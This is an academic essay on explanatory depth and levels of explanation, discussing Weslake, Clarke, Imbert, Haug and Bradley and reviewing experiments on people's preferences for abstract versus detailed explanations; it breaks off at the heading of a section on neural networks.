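Clarke (2016), in *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, generalizes the problem and names Weslake among ten philosophers whose arguments it defeats. His example is a piece of litmus paper that turned red in a solution. One explanation is that the solution was acidic, and a lower-level one is that it was a solution of hydrochloric acid. The first explanation abstracts away from which acid it was. Defenders of higher-level explanation infer that it abstracts away from something in every lower-level explanation, and so gives some understanding that none of them can.

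Clarke attacks this inference by constructing a lower-level explanation that is just as abstract. The construction requires four assumptions:

- **NECESS:** Lower states fix higher ones. If a solution of hydrochloric acid can be acidic, then it must be, and this "must" is absolute, so it would hold even if the laws of nature were different.
- **INFINITE:** An idealized inquirer can grasp infinitely long disjunctions.
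- **SPLIT or COMPOUND:** According to SPLIT, a concept that someone grasps as an explicit disjunction is really several concepts in combination. According to COMPOUND, any compound of lower states is itself a lower state. Only one of the two has to be true.
- **STATES:** Any explanation that refers only to lower states is a lower-level explanation.

We can list every possible lower-level state that guarantees acidity, such as being a solution of hydrochloric acid or being a solution of sulphuric acid. Necessarily, a solution is acidic if and only if it is in one of the listed states. So in any explanation that uses the word "acidic", we can replace the word with the list, in both the generalization and the particular component. Clarke calls the result a K-parallel explanation, after Jaegwon Kim. By the assumptions above, it is a lower-level explanation, and it applies to exactly the same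 possible systems as the original.

Clarke argues that there are exactly five ways to escape:

| Escape | Clarke's assessment |
|---|---|
| A. Deny INFINITE | This would turn the debate into a trivial one about how to define an ideal inquirer. |
| B. Deny NECESS | This is promising, but it abandons the mainstream position for something closer to emergentism. |
| C. Deny both SPLIT and COMPOUND | Whether this works depends on what "lower" means. |
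| D. Deny STATES | This is a matter of stipulation. |
| E. Show that the parallel explanation is less abstract | This fails. |

Weslake can't use A, because he has set aside human limitations. He can't easily use B either, because his conditions for greater abstraction require the molecular facts to fix the temperature and pressure in every logically possible case.

For C, Clarke distinguishes four meanings philosophers give to "lower". If lower states are more specific ones, COMPOUND is false, because "light blue or dark blue" is less specific than "light blue". COMPOUND is true if lower states are the intrinsic states of small things, such as molecules, or if they are states of a whole that consist in how its small parts are. If lower states are those that occupy a causal role, whether COMPOUND is true depends on disputed questions about causation. Clarke thinks Weslake is implicitly committed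 to something like the definition in terms of small things, though Weslake sometimes seems to have specificity in mind. If Clarke is right, Weslake can't use C either.

That leaves E, which Clarke takes Weslake to endorse. On Clarke's reading, Weslake measures abstractness by how general the cited facts are. Clarke calls this logical modesty in an earlier paper, *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail* (2015). The claim that Eve took over 1,000 milligrams of mescaline is more modest than the claim that she took exactly 2,500, because it follows from the exact claim but doesn't entail it. "The solution was acidic" and "the solution was in one of the listed states" entail each other, so neither is more modest. Given the assumptions, the argument seems unanswerable. It also doesn't depend on whether the laws of physics hold everywhere, so even Cartwright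 could accept it.

One might reply that "acidic" is better because it is simpler. Clarke discusses a gas that a flame heats while it pushes a piston. The internal energy rises because the heat supplied, Q, is greater than the work done, W. It is equally true that it rises because

(√Q + √W)(√Q − √W) > 0

If Q is 9 and W is 4, the left side is 5 × 1 = 5, which equals Q − W. Most of us find "Q is greater than W" much easier to understand. But a perfect mathematician would see immediately that the two claims are equivalent, and would gain nothing from the simpler one. Weslake has little basis for objecting, because he also denies that simplicity is an explanatory virtue.

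Clarke also remarks that logically equivalent claims always have the same evidential support, which bears on Weslake's suggestion about evidence. If a higher-level explanation really is equivalent to a disjunctive one, it is doubtful that an ideal inquirer could have better evidence for the higher-level one.

Clarke presents this only as a reason to reject one argument for higher-level explanations, and doesn't claim to prove that lower-level explanations can replace them. Higher-level explanations could still be abstract in some further way, and Haug argues that a disjunction can match a higher-level explanation's range and still be worse. But neither point would support Weslake's view that the advantage of higher-level explanations consists in their range.

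### Adding impossible gases to the list

Weslake's reply about a different mechanics worked because his list contained only physically possible arrangements. Clarke's list has no such limit, so it includes Newtonian gases, quantum gases and, if they are logically possible, gases made of a continuous fluid. The gas law therefore can't have a wider range than its parallel, and if range is all that matters, Weslake's reply fails against the longer list.

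One could resist by denying that the list could be complete. Clarke's construction requires that nothing could be in the higher state without being in one of the listed lower states. Some philosophers who define pain by its causes and effects allow that an immaterial soul could feel it. If that soul had no parts, "because it hurt" could explain why its owner winced, but no list of states of small parts would cover the case. This reply might rescue some psychological explanations, but it helps little with gases, because it is hard to make sense of a gas with no parts to press on the walls.

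A better reply for Weslake is that the longer list isn't an explanation from fundamental physics. Adding a continuous fluid to its particular component gains nothing if its general component still consists of laws about particles. We would also have to add the laws of the fluid and those of every other possible mechanics, each set paired with the right states. The result would be a catalogue of possible theories of physics, nearly all of them false.

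Clarke's own construction avoids this by translating the gas law too. The general component is then the claim that any mole of gas in one of the states listed for 300 kelvin and 50 litres is also in one of the states listed for 50 kilopascals. This is the gas law in an extremely long notation, not a law of motion, and it would be strange to credit physics with its range.

This reply is close to escape D, since it allows an explanation to refer only to lower states without belonging to the lower science. Clarke treats D as a stipulation, but Weslake has some independent reason for it. Weslake defined fundamentalism as a claim about what fundamental physics can explain, and fundamental physics is presumably the study of the basic laws that actually hold.

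Autonomy survives on these terms, but it looks less impressive. The gas law would be deeper than physics only because it also covers gases for which our physics is false. A fundamentalist can reply that physicists could describe those gases too, and that an explanation of this gas's pressure is no worse for not applying to gases that can't exist. Weslake would then need to show that covering the impossible gases improves our explanation of the actual one.

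## Whether range itself makes an explanation better

Weslake's central reason for counting range as a kind of depth is that it best explains why autonomy is true. Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, objects that this reasoning is circular if the aim is to show that higher-level explanations can be better. People who deny autonomy do not need anything to explain why it is true. He adds that the argument gives no account of why range would be a virtue, and that something else might explain the advantage better. (When Bradley quotes Weslake he replaces "abstraction" with "omitting details", which is not quite the same thing, but the objection works just as well with the original word.)

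The objection is right, but its scope is limited. To persuade a fundamentalist, Weslake has to rely on his other cases, in which scientists seem to value range for its own sake.

Most of these cases don't help. For example, Weslake cites an explanation of scaling laws, such as the fact that an animal sixteen times as heavy as another uses only about eight times as much energy. The explanation relies on how blood vessels branch, repeating the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. It covers a huge range of possible animals, but a fundamentalist can say about it whatever they say about the gas law. The same goes for his suggestion that a probabilistic explanation can be preferable to a deterministic one. A biologist may explain the spread of a trait by its effect on animals' chances of survival, without tracing how each animal died, but this is again a higher-level explanation competing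 with a lower-level one.

A better case would compare two explanations from physics, because a preference between them couldn't be a disguised preference for the other sciences. Weslake has one, the theory of inflation, which allows for many more starting conditions than the standard big bang theory. But the two theories are rivals, and at most one is right. The wider range may just be evidence for inflation, since it makes what astronomers observe less of a coincidence. That would be a reason to believe the theory, not a reason to think it explains more deeply if true.

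### Kepler's law of areas

A cleaner case comes from Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*. Kepler's second law says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation uses the planet's angular momentum, L. Let r be the arrow from the sun to the planet, p the planet's momentum, m its mass and F the force on it. Then

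L = r × p

dL/dt = r × dp/dt = r × F

d(area)/dt = |L| / 2m

Here × is a product of two arrows that is zero when they lie along the same line. The sun's gravity pulls the planet along the line that joins them, so r × F is zero. L therefore never changes, and the planet sweeps out area at a constant rate. The middle line of the derivation relies on Newton's second law in full, that a planet's momentum changes at a rate exactly equal to the force.

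Newton's own explanation requires less. He divides the motion into short, equal time steps, with the sun at S. In one step the planet moves from A to B. With no force acting, it would go equally far in the same direction in the next step, to c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas, because their bases AB and Bc are equal and they have the same height. If a pull towards the sun at B shifts the planet parallel to SB, it arrives at C instead of c. Sliding one corner of a triangle parallel to the opposite side doesn't change the area, so SBC has the same area as SBc. This holds however far the pull shifts the planet, as long as the shift is parallel to SB.

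The triangle explanation therefore shows that the law of areas would still hold if, for example, doubling a force quadrupled its effect. The angular-momentum explanation doesn't show this, because it assumes the exact second law, but it does answer questions about how the areas would change if something pushed the planet sideways. Neither explanation answers all the questions that the other does, so Imbert concludes that Woodward's measure of depth can't rank them. He thinks the triangle explanation is deeper, because it includes only what is relevant to the law of areas. He proposes to measure depth by the range of circumstances in which, according to the explanation, the explanandum would still have occurred. For a deductive explanation, these are the circumstances in which all its premises are true.

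This is nearly the same as Weslake's abstraction, although Imbert doesn't discuss him. It also gives Weslake a better answer to the charge of circularity. Both explanations come from classical mechanics, and both are correct if classical mechanics is, so a fundamentalist can agree that the triangle explanation is better in one respect without conceding anything about chemistry or psychology.

Weslake and Imbert disagree about how much range matters. Weslake weighs it against invariance, while Imbert treats invariance as useful for controlling things but inessential to depth. We can explain tonight's configuration of planets from their earlier positions and momenta using either Kepler's laws or Newton's. If we ignore the planets' pull on one another, Kepler's laws hold for these planets whenever Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do, but they could also hold under some other laws of motion.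 The explanation that uses Kepler's laws therefore has the wider range, and on Imbert's measure it is deeper. Weslake can agree that it is more abstract and still rank Newton's explanation higher overall, because Newton's laws are so much more invariant. Weslake's verdict is more plausible, since it would be strange if moving from Kepler's laws to Newton's had made our explanation of the planets' positions shallower.

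Imbert also warns that his measure can't be used alone. A fact holds in every circumstance in which it obtains, and no premise can hold in more of them, so the best explanation of the pressure would be that the pressure is what it is. Weslake's account would face the same problem, which is one reason it matters that Weslake uses abstraction to rank only things that already count as explanations.

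### Relevance without range

The triangle explanation covers more possible worlds than its competitor, and it leaves out something that makes no difference to the areas. Either fact could make it the better explanation. Haug argues that leaving out irrelevant features improves an explanation even when its range stays the same. If a loud cry of "shatter" breaks a wine glass, the pitch and loudness of the sound explain the breakage, and adding what the word means makes the explanation worse.

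In that example, dropping the meaning also widens the range, since the explanation then covers cries in any language. Haug's sphere, which moves in a straight line without spinning, is supposed to separate the two. If v is its constant speed and θ the angle through which it has turned, the longer explanation of its position x at time t is:

x = x₀ + vt

θ = θ₀ + ωt, with ω = 0

Haug prefers the shorter explanation, which drops the idle second line. The two explanations apply to exactly the same spheres, as he assumes, only if leaving out spin implies that the sphere isn't spinning. If the shorter explanation simply doesn't mention spin, it also fits every spinning sphere, because spin makes no difference to where the sphere's centre is. It then has the wider range, and Weslake can also explain its advantage.

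Haug's other example, taken from the philosopher Eleanor Knox, has the opposite problem. A diesel engine needs no spark plugs, because its piston compresses the air so fast that almost no heat escapes. When physicists ignore heat transfer, they find that T × V^0.4 stays constant for air, where T is temperature and V is volume. Compressing air at 300 kelvin to a sixteenth of its volume therefore raises it to about 900 kelvin, hot enough to ignite the fuel. Ignoring heat transfer doesn't widen the range here, because heat transfer is relevant and the equation is false of a cylinder that loses a lot of heat. On a very cold morning the cylinder walls can take so much heat from the air that the engine won't start. An explanation that mentioned heat transfer and set it to zero would give us more information about what the ignition depends on, and it is hard to see why it would be worse.

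Such examples are hard to find because dropping a quantity that makes no difference usually widens an explanation's range. An explanation that specifies the quantity's value excludes systems with other values. The main exceptions are explanations that mention the quantity but allow it every possible value, as a list of all possible microstates does.

Haug's strongest case is a list of this kind that describes every possible way to build Putnam's square peg, with the descriptions joined by "or". The list covers exactly the same pegs as "a rigid square peg of this size", but it refers to atomic details such as bond angles, which the shorter description leaves out. Haug compares this to colour, which varies in hue, saturation and brightness. "Red" covers a larger region of colour space than "scarlet" does, so it applies to more things. A description of hue alone drops the other two dimensions,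 which he counts as a different kind of abstraction because it need not apply to more things.

If Haug is right, the gas law is a better explanation than a list of every possible molecular arrangement, even if the two have exactly the same range. Weslake counts two such explanations as equivalent. Haug can't settle the disagreement by pointing out that nobody could read the list, because in *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance; or, Why Do the Special Sciences Exist?* (2011) he insists that the advantage does not depend on human limitations.

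Clarke replies to an earlier version of this view, in which Haug spoke of causal powers instead of dimensions. Juliet drinks a potion and dies. We can explain her death by saying that she took morphine, or that she took a drug that slows the heart and lungs. If morphine were the only such drug, both explanations would apply to the same cases. The second sounds better, since morphine also relieves pain, which had nothing to do with her death. But the difference seems to vanish if we say that she took morphine and that morphine slows the heart and lungs. Clarke concludes that the better explanation only makes the important power more salient.

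The list of pegs seems to be in the same position. Once told that the bond angles make no difference, a perfect reasoner would apparently gain nothing from switching to the shorter description. Weslake's verdict is therefore more plausible here, but it is awkward for him, because the gas law then loses its advantage whenever a list can match its range. He also can't exclude relevance from his account entirely, since his non-redundancy condition already counts irrelevant parts against an explanation, whatever their effect on its range.

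### Bradley's bases and links

In Bradley's simpler theory, extra information never makes an explanation worse. He divides an explanation into a base and a link, which correspond to Weslake's particular and general components, and argues that each should be as logically strong as possible. One claim is stronger than another if it entails the other but isn't entailed by it. Adding a detail to the base makes the base stronger, but adding one to the if-clause of the link makes the link weaker, because the link then applies to fewer cases.

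His main illustration comes from Jackson and Pettit. Bob coughs during a concert and the conductor is annoyed, but anyone else's cough would have been just as annoying. It is unclear whether a good explanation should mention Bob. There are three ways to combine the bases and links:

| Base | Link | Possible concerts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bob coughed | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed | Bob coughs, and the conductor minds Bob's coughs |
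| Someone coughed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed | Someone coughs, and the conductor minds everyone's coughs |
| Bob coughed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed | Bob coughs, and the conductor minds everyone's coughs |

Bradley prefers the explanation in the bottom row. It names Bob in the base, where his name adds information, but not in the link, where his name would take information away. So those who want to mention Bob and those who want to leave him out are both partly right.

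The bottom row also has the narrowest range of the three, since any concert that it covers is one that both of the others cover. This is no accident. The more an explanation claims, the fewer possible systems fit it, so strengthening an explanation can never widen its range. Weslake can still accept Bradley's preference for a strong link, because the general link tells us what would have happened if Alice had coughed instead, and he counts that as invariance. They disagree about the base. For the gas, Bradley's view favours a base that lists the position and momentum of every molecule, even if the link is the gas law. (One would also have to add a principle saying that molecules in that state make up a gas at 300 kelvin.)

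Bradley bases his theory on what makes any belief good. The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is true, but it isn't as good as a belief can be, because it tells us so little. He suggests that being informative makes an explanation better for the same reason that it makes a belief better.

Bradley's theory handles some cases better than Weslake's. "Sandy is a man or takes birth control pills" is a poor explanation of why Sandy doesn't get pregnant, and Bradley can say that this is because its base is too weak, without first having to define redundancy. In Molière's joke, a drug puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. This covers every possible sleeping drug, so it has a much wider range than an explanation that cites the brain receptors on which morphine acts. Bradley can say that the link is true by definition and therefore gives us no information about the world. Judged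 by abstraction alone, the joke would rank above the real explanation, so Weslake would have to say that it doesn't explain anything.

But Bradley's theory gives us no reason to stop adding to the base. He imagines a curious Greek who asks why Socrates died. She learns that he drank poison, then that it was hemlock, then that hemlock contains coniine, which paralyses muscles by blocking certain receptors, and she keeps asking until the answers come from physics. Each answer seems to improve the explanation. An objector then asks whether it would also help to add that Socrates held the cup in his left hand. Bradley says that it would, and he thinks an ideal explanation would contain every true sentence. He says we are reluctant to agree because our time is limited and because we follow the rules of polite conversation.

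To make this less odd, he imagines someone who believes in Dexter, a god who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with their right hand. This person knows that Socrates was right-handed and can't understand why he died until they learn that he drank with his left hand. The example shows that this fact could clear up somebody's confusion, but not that it helps explain the death, because Dexter doesn't exist and the hand made no difference. On Weslake's account, mentioning the hand makes the explanation less abstract, since it excludes everyone who drank with their right hand, and adds nothing in return. This verdict is more plausible, though Haug would reach it just as easily by saying that the hand is irrelevant.

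Bradley also has to prefer the angular-momentum explanation of Kepler's law, because Newton's exact second law is stronger than the claim that a force changes momentum in its own direction. Anyone who finds the triangle explanation deeper in some respect has a reason to doubt that strength is all that matters.

### Four kinds of abstractness

The question is difficult partly because philosophers mean different things when they call an explanation abstract. Clarke distinguishes four meanings, using the example of Eve, who takes mescaline and hallucinates. Suppose the dose needed depends on an animal's species, sex and body mass, and is 1,000 milligrams for a woman of Eve's size.

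| Clarke's term | More abstract | Less abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Primary jurisdiction: which individuals the generalization covers | All mammals | Only humans |
| Secondary jurisdiction: which states it covers | Every dose | Only doses of 0–1 mg and 5,000–5,001 mg |
| Logical modesty: how little the cited fact claims | Eve took over 1,000 mg | Eve took exactly 2,500 mg |
| Cognitive transparency: how easy the wording makes it to see what follows | Over 1,000 mg | Over 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)² mg |

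One can change any of these without changing the others. The logical modesty that Clarke attributes to Weslake is close to abstraction but not the same. Newton's laws and Kepler's laws both explain the planets' positions from the same earlier positions and momenta. The facts cited in the two explanations are therefore equally modest, but the explanations differ in range because their laws differ.

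Higher-level explanations are often more abstract in only some of these ways. Clarke imagines two epidemiologists who explain why over a million people carried the herpes virus in 1990. The first traces the chain of infections that led to each carrier. The second cites the number of carriers in 1989, the pattern of sexual relationships in the society and its attitude to condoms, and uses an equation to predict the number a year later. The equation covers societies and the first epidemiologist's generalization covers individual people, so neither covers a broader class of things. The population-level explanation is more abstract only in that it cites more modest facts and is easier to follow, and the latter would not help a perfect reasoner.

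Clarke also asks whether a kind of abstractness is an intrinsic virtue, which improves our understanding of the case at hand, or an extrinsic one, which only makes the explanation useful for other cases. He finds Weslake ambiguous on this point, and it matters a great deal for his argument.

Modesty does seem to be an intrinsic virtue in a short, casual explanation. If someone tells us only that Eve took over 1,000 milligrams, we infer that any dose above that would have had the same effect and that a smaller one wouldn't. If they tell us that she took exactly 2,500, we infer only that this dose made her hallucinate and that no mescaline at all would not have. We learn more from the modest remark about what the hallucination depended on. But this benefit disappears if both explanations include the threshold. The explanation with "over 1,000" still covers more possible people than the one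 with "exactly 2,500", so Weslake has to count it as deeper in one respect. Clarke doubts that modesty matters much once an explanation includes its generalization explicitly. His view is more plausible when it comes to understanding Eve, because someone who knows her exact dose and the threshold can answer every question that someone with the modest explanation can, and can also say how far over the threshold she was.

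The modest explanation is still more useful in other cases, since one can reuse it unchanged for a woman of the same size who took 1,500 milligrams. The gas law has the same advantage over the molecular explanation, because one can reuse it for any other mole of gas at the same temperature and volume. Weslake defines depth broadly, as a measure of an explanation's value, so he could count this advantage as a kind of depth. But a fundamentalist could then agree that the gas law is easier to reuse and still deny that it better explains why the pressure in this cylinder is P′.

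## What experiments show about preferences for abstract explanations

The debate about depth began with the impression that explanations in chemistry or psychology are sometimes deeper than complete physical ones. Psychologists can measure whether people share this impression, and which people do. A direct test of abstraction would give people two correct explanations of the same event that answer the same w-questions and are equally easy to follow, but cover different ranges of possible systems. Existing experiments sometimes come close to this, but all of them vary something else as well.

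### Landslides, vodka and ethyl chloride

The closest comparison comes from six online experiments on everyday events, with 323 participants in all. In the first, 61 people read a newspaper-style report of a landslide and rated three explanations on a slider from poor to excellent. The concrete explanation cited a 37-degree slope, soil particles 2/64 of an inch across and 13% vegetation cover. The abstract one cited a steep slope, fine particles and sparse vegetation. The third was the concrete explanation plus three irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil and whether the plants were edible.

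The abstract explanation fits every hillside that the concrete one fits and many others, so it is more abstract in Weslake's sense. Participants rated it lowest. It scored about half a standard deviation below the concrete explanation, both here and in a second experiment about a poor strawberry harvest. Participants did not mark down the explanation with irrelevant facts, although they said these facts had little causal role. They also did not consider the abstract factors weaker causes, and in the landslide case they rated these factors slightly higher as causes than the exact figures.

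The other four experiments each used twelve short stories and changed one detail at a time. The averages below are for all twelve stories, with one story as an example:

| Participants | More detailed explanation | Average | Less detailed explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A driver crashed after eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics | 77 | He crashed after an excessive amount of alcohol | 67 |
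| 36 | A warehouse burned because it held ethyl chloride | 68 | It burned because it held a highly flammable material | 83 |
| 61 | The driver had those eleven drinks at Joe's bar | 70 | He had those eleven drinks | 76 |
| 44 | A man fell ill from carbon dioxide at the school where he worked | 74 | He fell ill from carbon dioxide | 75 |

The first two rows show opposite preferences. Participants preferred the detail when they could work out for themselves why it mattered, and the abstract description when they couldn't. Most people know that eleven drinks are too many for a driver, but few know what ethyl chloride does.

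This pattern fits Clarke's view better than Weslake's. Clarke thinks modest claims help mainly when an explanation leaves its generalization unstated. "A highly flammable material" covers more possible fires than "ethyl chloride", but it also lets a non-chemist see why there was a fire. One could test which of these matters by comparing it with "ethyl chloride, which is highly flammable".

The last two rows concern relevance and don't clearly support any of the theories. Participants rated an explanation lower for mentioning Joe's bar, which Bradley's theory doesn't predict, but not for mentioning the school, though Haug would count that as a defect.

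Detail may appeal to people because it helps them picture what happened. In *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo point out that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete details, whereas most theories of what explanations are for favour general relationships. People also seem to want to know how a cause produced its effect. In the five experiments of *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, information about mechanisms affected ratings of explanations more than it affected judgments about causes. The molecular explanation of P′ should do well in this respect, since it describes every collision.

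### Warm tanks and blue wings

People favour abstraction more when they evaluate general claims. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), told 450 participants about experiments on an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, 70% of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1% of those raised in a cold tank, whether humid or dry. Participants were given different figures for a warm, humid tank. They then rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary of the findings. The short claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed claim was that a warm, humid tank does.

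If humidity affects the chance of blue wings, the short claim leaves out some information. Kinney and Lombrozo measure the loss by mutual information, as in the case of Jones's smoking. When the chances in humid and dry warm tanks are 98% and 70%, the average for warm tanks is 84%. With each kind of tank equally common, ignoring humidity loses

½H(0.84) − ¼H(0.98) − ¼H(0.70) ≈ 0.06 bits

| Blue wings in a warm, humid tank | Information lost (bits) | Participants who rated the short claim above the detailed one |
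|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 | 10% |

On average, participants preferred the short claim when it lost no information and the detailed claim when the short one lost 0.06 bits. Between those levels, they showed no significant preference. In a second experiment, 483 people rated the short claim before they saw the detailed one, and the preference again reversed as the loss increased.

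A third experiment, with 458 people, tested the rival explanation that people simply favour whichever cause most raises the chance of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo chose figures for which this explanation and information loss predicted different ratings, and information loss predicted the actual ratings better.

So people tend to leave out a condition that makes no difference, as proportionality permits. But the preference is modest, since only about a third of participants rated the shorter claim strictly higher even when it lost nothing. Some of them may also have found the longer claim misleading, because saying that a warm, humid tank causes blue wings suggests that a dry one would not.

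These experiments also don't test abstraction in Weslake's sense. Participants rated generalizations, not explanations of a particular component or insect, so the experiments varied something closer to scope. Kinney and Lombrozo make a similar point about the earlier preference for detail. They argue that explaining why one tree stopped bearing fruit is a different task from finding a pattern such as "poisonous fungi cause trees to stop bearing fruit", and that different standards may apply. That is a sensible way to reconcile the results, but it is inconvenient for Weslake because his main example, the pressure of one gas on one occasion, is more like the landslide than the insects.

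Three further experiments brought in the participants' goals. In one, a pharmacist decides which headache medicines to stock. The drug Reptol comes in two types, one that helps over 80% of patients and one that helps 70%. A pharmacist who wants medicines that help at least half of patients can ignore the type, but one who requires 80% cannot. Kinney and Lombrozo report that people's preferences followed how valuable the omitted information was for the decision. This supports Kinney's view that the right amount of detail depends on somebody's interests, whereas Weslake wants abstract explanations to have an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

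### Stability, breadth and guidance

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested whether people prefer causal relationships that hold in varied circumstances. They call this property stability, but Weslake calls it portability and uses "stability" for something else.

In their first experiment, 182 participants read about invented plants, minerals and animals, including lizard-like creatures called zelmos. Zelmos that ate yona plants were about 40 percentage points more likely to have sore antennas than those that did not. In one condition, this difference was the same whether the zelmos drank salty or fresh water. In the other, it was over 80 points for those that drank salty water and almost zero for the rest, so the average was still about 40. Participants then rated their agreement with claims such as "eating yonas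 causes their antennas to become sore" from 1 to 7. They agreed much less when the effect depended on the water. This was equally true for general claims and claims about a single zelmo called Timmy, so asking about a particular case does not always change people's standards.

A relationship that depends on salty water also holds for fewer zelmos, and participants might have been reacting to that. A second experiment, with 393 people, therefore varied how common the salty water was, from 30% of the population to 70%. This had no reliable effect, and participants still preferred the relationship that held in both kinds of water. The result agrees with the assumption, shared by Weslake, Hitchcock and Woodward, that the number of actual cases is not what matters.

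The third experiment used a more realistic story about the B vitamin folate and bone density. The 201 participants were more willing to take folate if it worked for people with either variant of a gene than if it worked only for people with one of them. They didn't know which variant they had, and the average benefit was the same in both cases. The experiments in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* produced similar results.

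This is good evidence that people value one kind of invariance. It doesn't support the case for autonomy, because Weslake holds that fundamental physics ranks first on every kind of invariance.

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that stability in their sense combines two separate virtues:

- **Breadth:** One generalization is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance in which the other holds, and in some more. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, by causing blood clots, but so can smoking. "Clots cause embolisms" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms".
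- **Guidance:** One generalization is more guiding than another if it states a condition that the other leaves out. Only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers the same cases of heart disease as "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it also tells us which patients to worry about.

A person's goal determines which virtue matters more. A health official who wants fewer embolisms in the whole population needs a broad generalization, while a doctor designing a test for pregnant women needs to know when pregnancy leads to an embolism.

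Blanchard and colleagues argue that, on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, only guidance makes one explanation better than another. Citing Jane's clots shows what would have happened without them, and citing her pregnancy shows what would have happened had she not been pregnant. Neither set of answers includes the other, so counting w-questions gives no reason to prefer the explanation that cites the clots. Breadth fits a different ideal of explanation, which is to show that the event would have happened even if the circumstances had been somewhat different.

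That ideal is close to Weslake's, and in Jane's case the broader generalization gives a more abstract explanation, because it also covers smokers with clots. But breadth is a property of a generalization, while abstraction is a property of the whole explanation. Blanchard and colleagues note that a law without exceptions is as broad and as guiding as it can be. The laws of physics would then rank first on breadth and guidance, even in an explanation that lists every molecule's position and momentum and so fits few gases.

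The zelmo experiments don't show whether people were responding to a claim's breadth or to how well it guides. If yonas cause soreness only in zelmos that drink salty water, the claim that yonas cause soreness is narrow and also gives poor guidance. Adding "in zelmos that drink salty water" would separate the two virtues, because it improves the guidance without making the claim broader. But participants rated only claims that left the water out.

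### Adding a lower-level science

In several studies from 2008 onwards, people rated explanations of psychological findings more highly when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. This suggests that adding material from a lower-level science makes explanations more satisfying, which it should not do if higher-level explanations generally seem deeper. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016), asked whether the effect reflects a general preference for reductive explanations.

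The study's final sample was 147 online workers and 112 students. It used findings from six fields, arranged in a hierarchy from physics up to social science. Each participant rated twelve explanations from −3 to 3. Half of the participants read explanations that used only terms from the same field as the finding, while the other half read explanations that also mentioned something from the field below. For example, one finding was that male lizards of one species bob their heads at other males. One explanation was that they are defending their territory, and the reductive version added that aggression is associated with higher testosterone. Experts checked that such additions explained nothing further.

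The reductive explanations scored 1.26 on average and the others 1.04. Good explanations scored 1.76 and circular or otherwise empty ones 0.53, a difference more than five times as large. In social science the effect went the other way, and people rated explanations lower when they mentioned psychology.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have mostly failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failed attempt by Boyce and colleagues (2023) to repeat the fuller study that Hopkins and colleagues published in a journal. This is weak evidence on its own, because the new study also failed to find a clear difference between good and bad explanations. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* They ran three preregistered experiments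 with similar and sometimes identical materials and did not find the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, found that students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without superfluous neuroscience.

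Even if the effect were secure, it would have little bearing on fundamentalism, because the reductive explanation of the lizards kept the higher-level explanation and added a sentence about hormones. The equivalent comparison for the gas would be between the gas law and the gas law plus a remark about molecules, but Weslake compares the gas law with a full derivation from mechanics. A more relevant question is which science people think should investigate a topic. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people this about topics in six fields, and they often chose methods from the topic's own field. This is some evidence that people don't regard a lower level as automatically better.

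### Generality, simplicity and good judgment

Psychologists have also tested preferences for "general" and "simple" explanations, but these words usually mean something other than abstraction. In *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger (2017) varied generality by changing the number of people in a fictitious study. When participants already found a hypothesis credible, such as that steroids are associated with physical strength, they rated its explanatory power higher if the sample was larger. A larger sample gives us more reason to trust a result, but it doesn't make the explanation apply to more possible cases.

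Colombo and colleagues also describe an earlier study that measured generality by the number of facts explained. In its example, pregnancy explains both Silvia's upset stomach and her recent weight gain, while giving up exercise explains only the weight gain. This measure is closer to Kitcher's unification.

*Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, by Jones, reports seven experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues suggesting that people like simple explanations because they like achieving any goal efficiently. If part of the gas law's appeal comes from this preference, Weslake can't count that part toward the law's explanatory value, because he denies that simplicity is an explanatory virtue.

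The experiments give little support to the claim that people find abstract explanations of single events deeper. Weslake can reply that people often judge explanations badly. Weisberg and colleagues cite evidence that a feeling of understanding is often a poor guide to accuracy, and that people prefer longer explanations and ones that only give the phenomenon an empty label. They also describe the preference for explanations with irrelevant neuroscience as one found in people without advanced training, so scientists may have better standards. Weslake appeals to scientists' practice, and probably few of the people who rated the landslide explanations were geologists.

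The reply is fair, but if untrained people's preference for detail is no evidence against abstraction, then the mere fact that the gas law seems deeper to someone is no evidence for abstraction either. Scientists' impressions might be better evidence, but no scientist has ever had the molecular explanation to compare with the gas law.

A better experiment would ask physicists to compare two explanations they can follow completely, such as the triangle and angular-momentum explanations of Kepler's law of areas. If most found the triangle explanation deeper in some respect, Weslake and Haug would still disagree about whether its range or its relevance explained the preference. But a fundamentalist could not dismiss the preference as a bias towards the higher-level sciences, or attribute it to the other explanation being too long to read.

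## Explaining a neural network by its weights or by its algorithm

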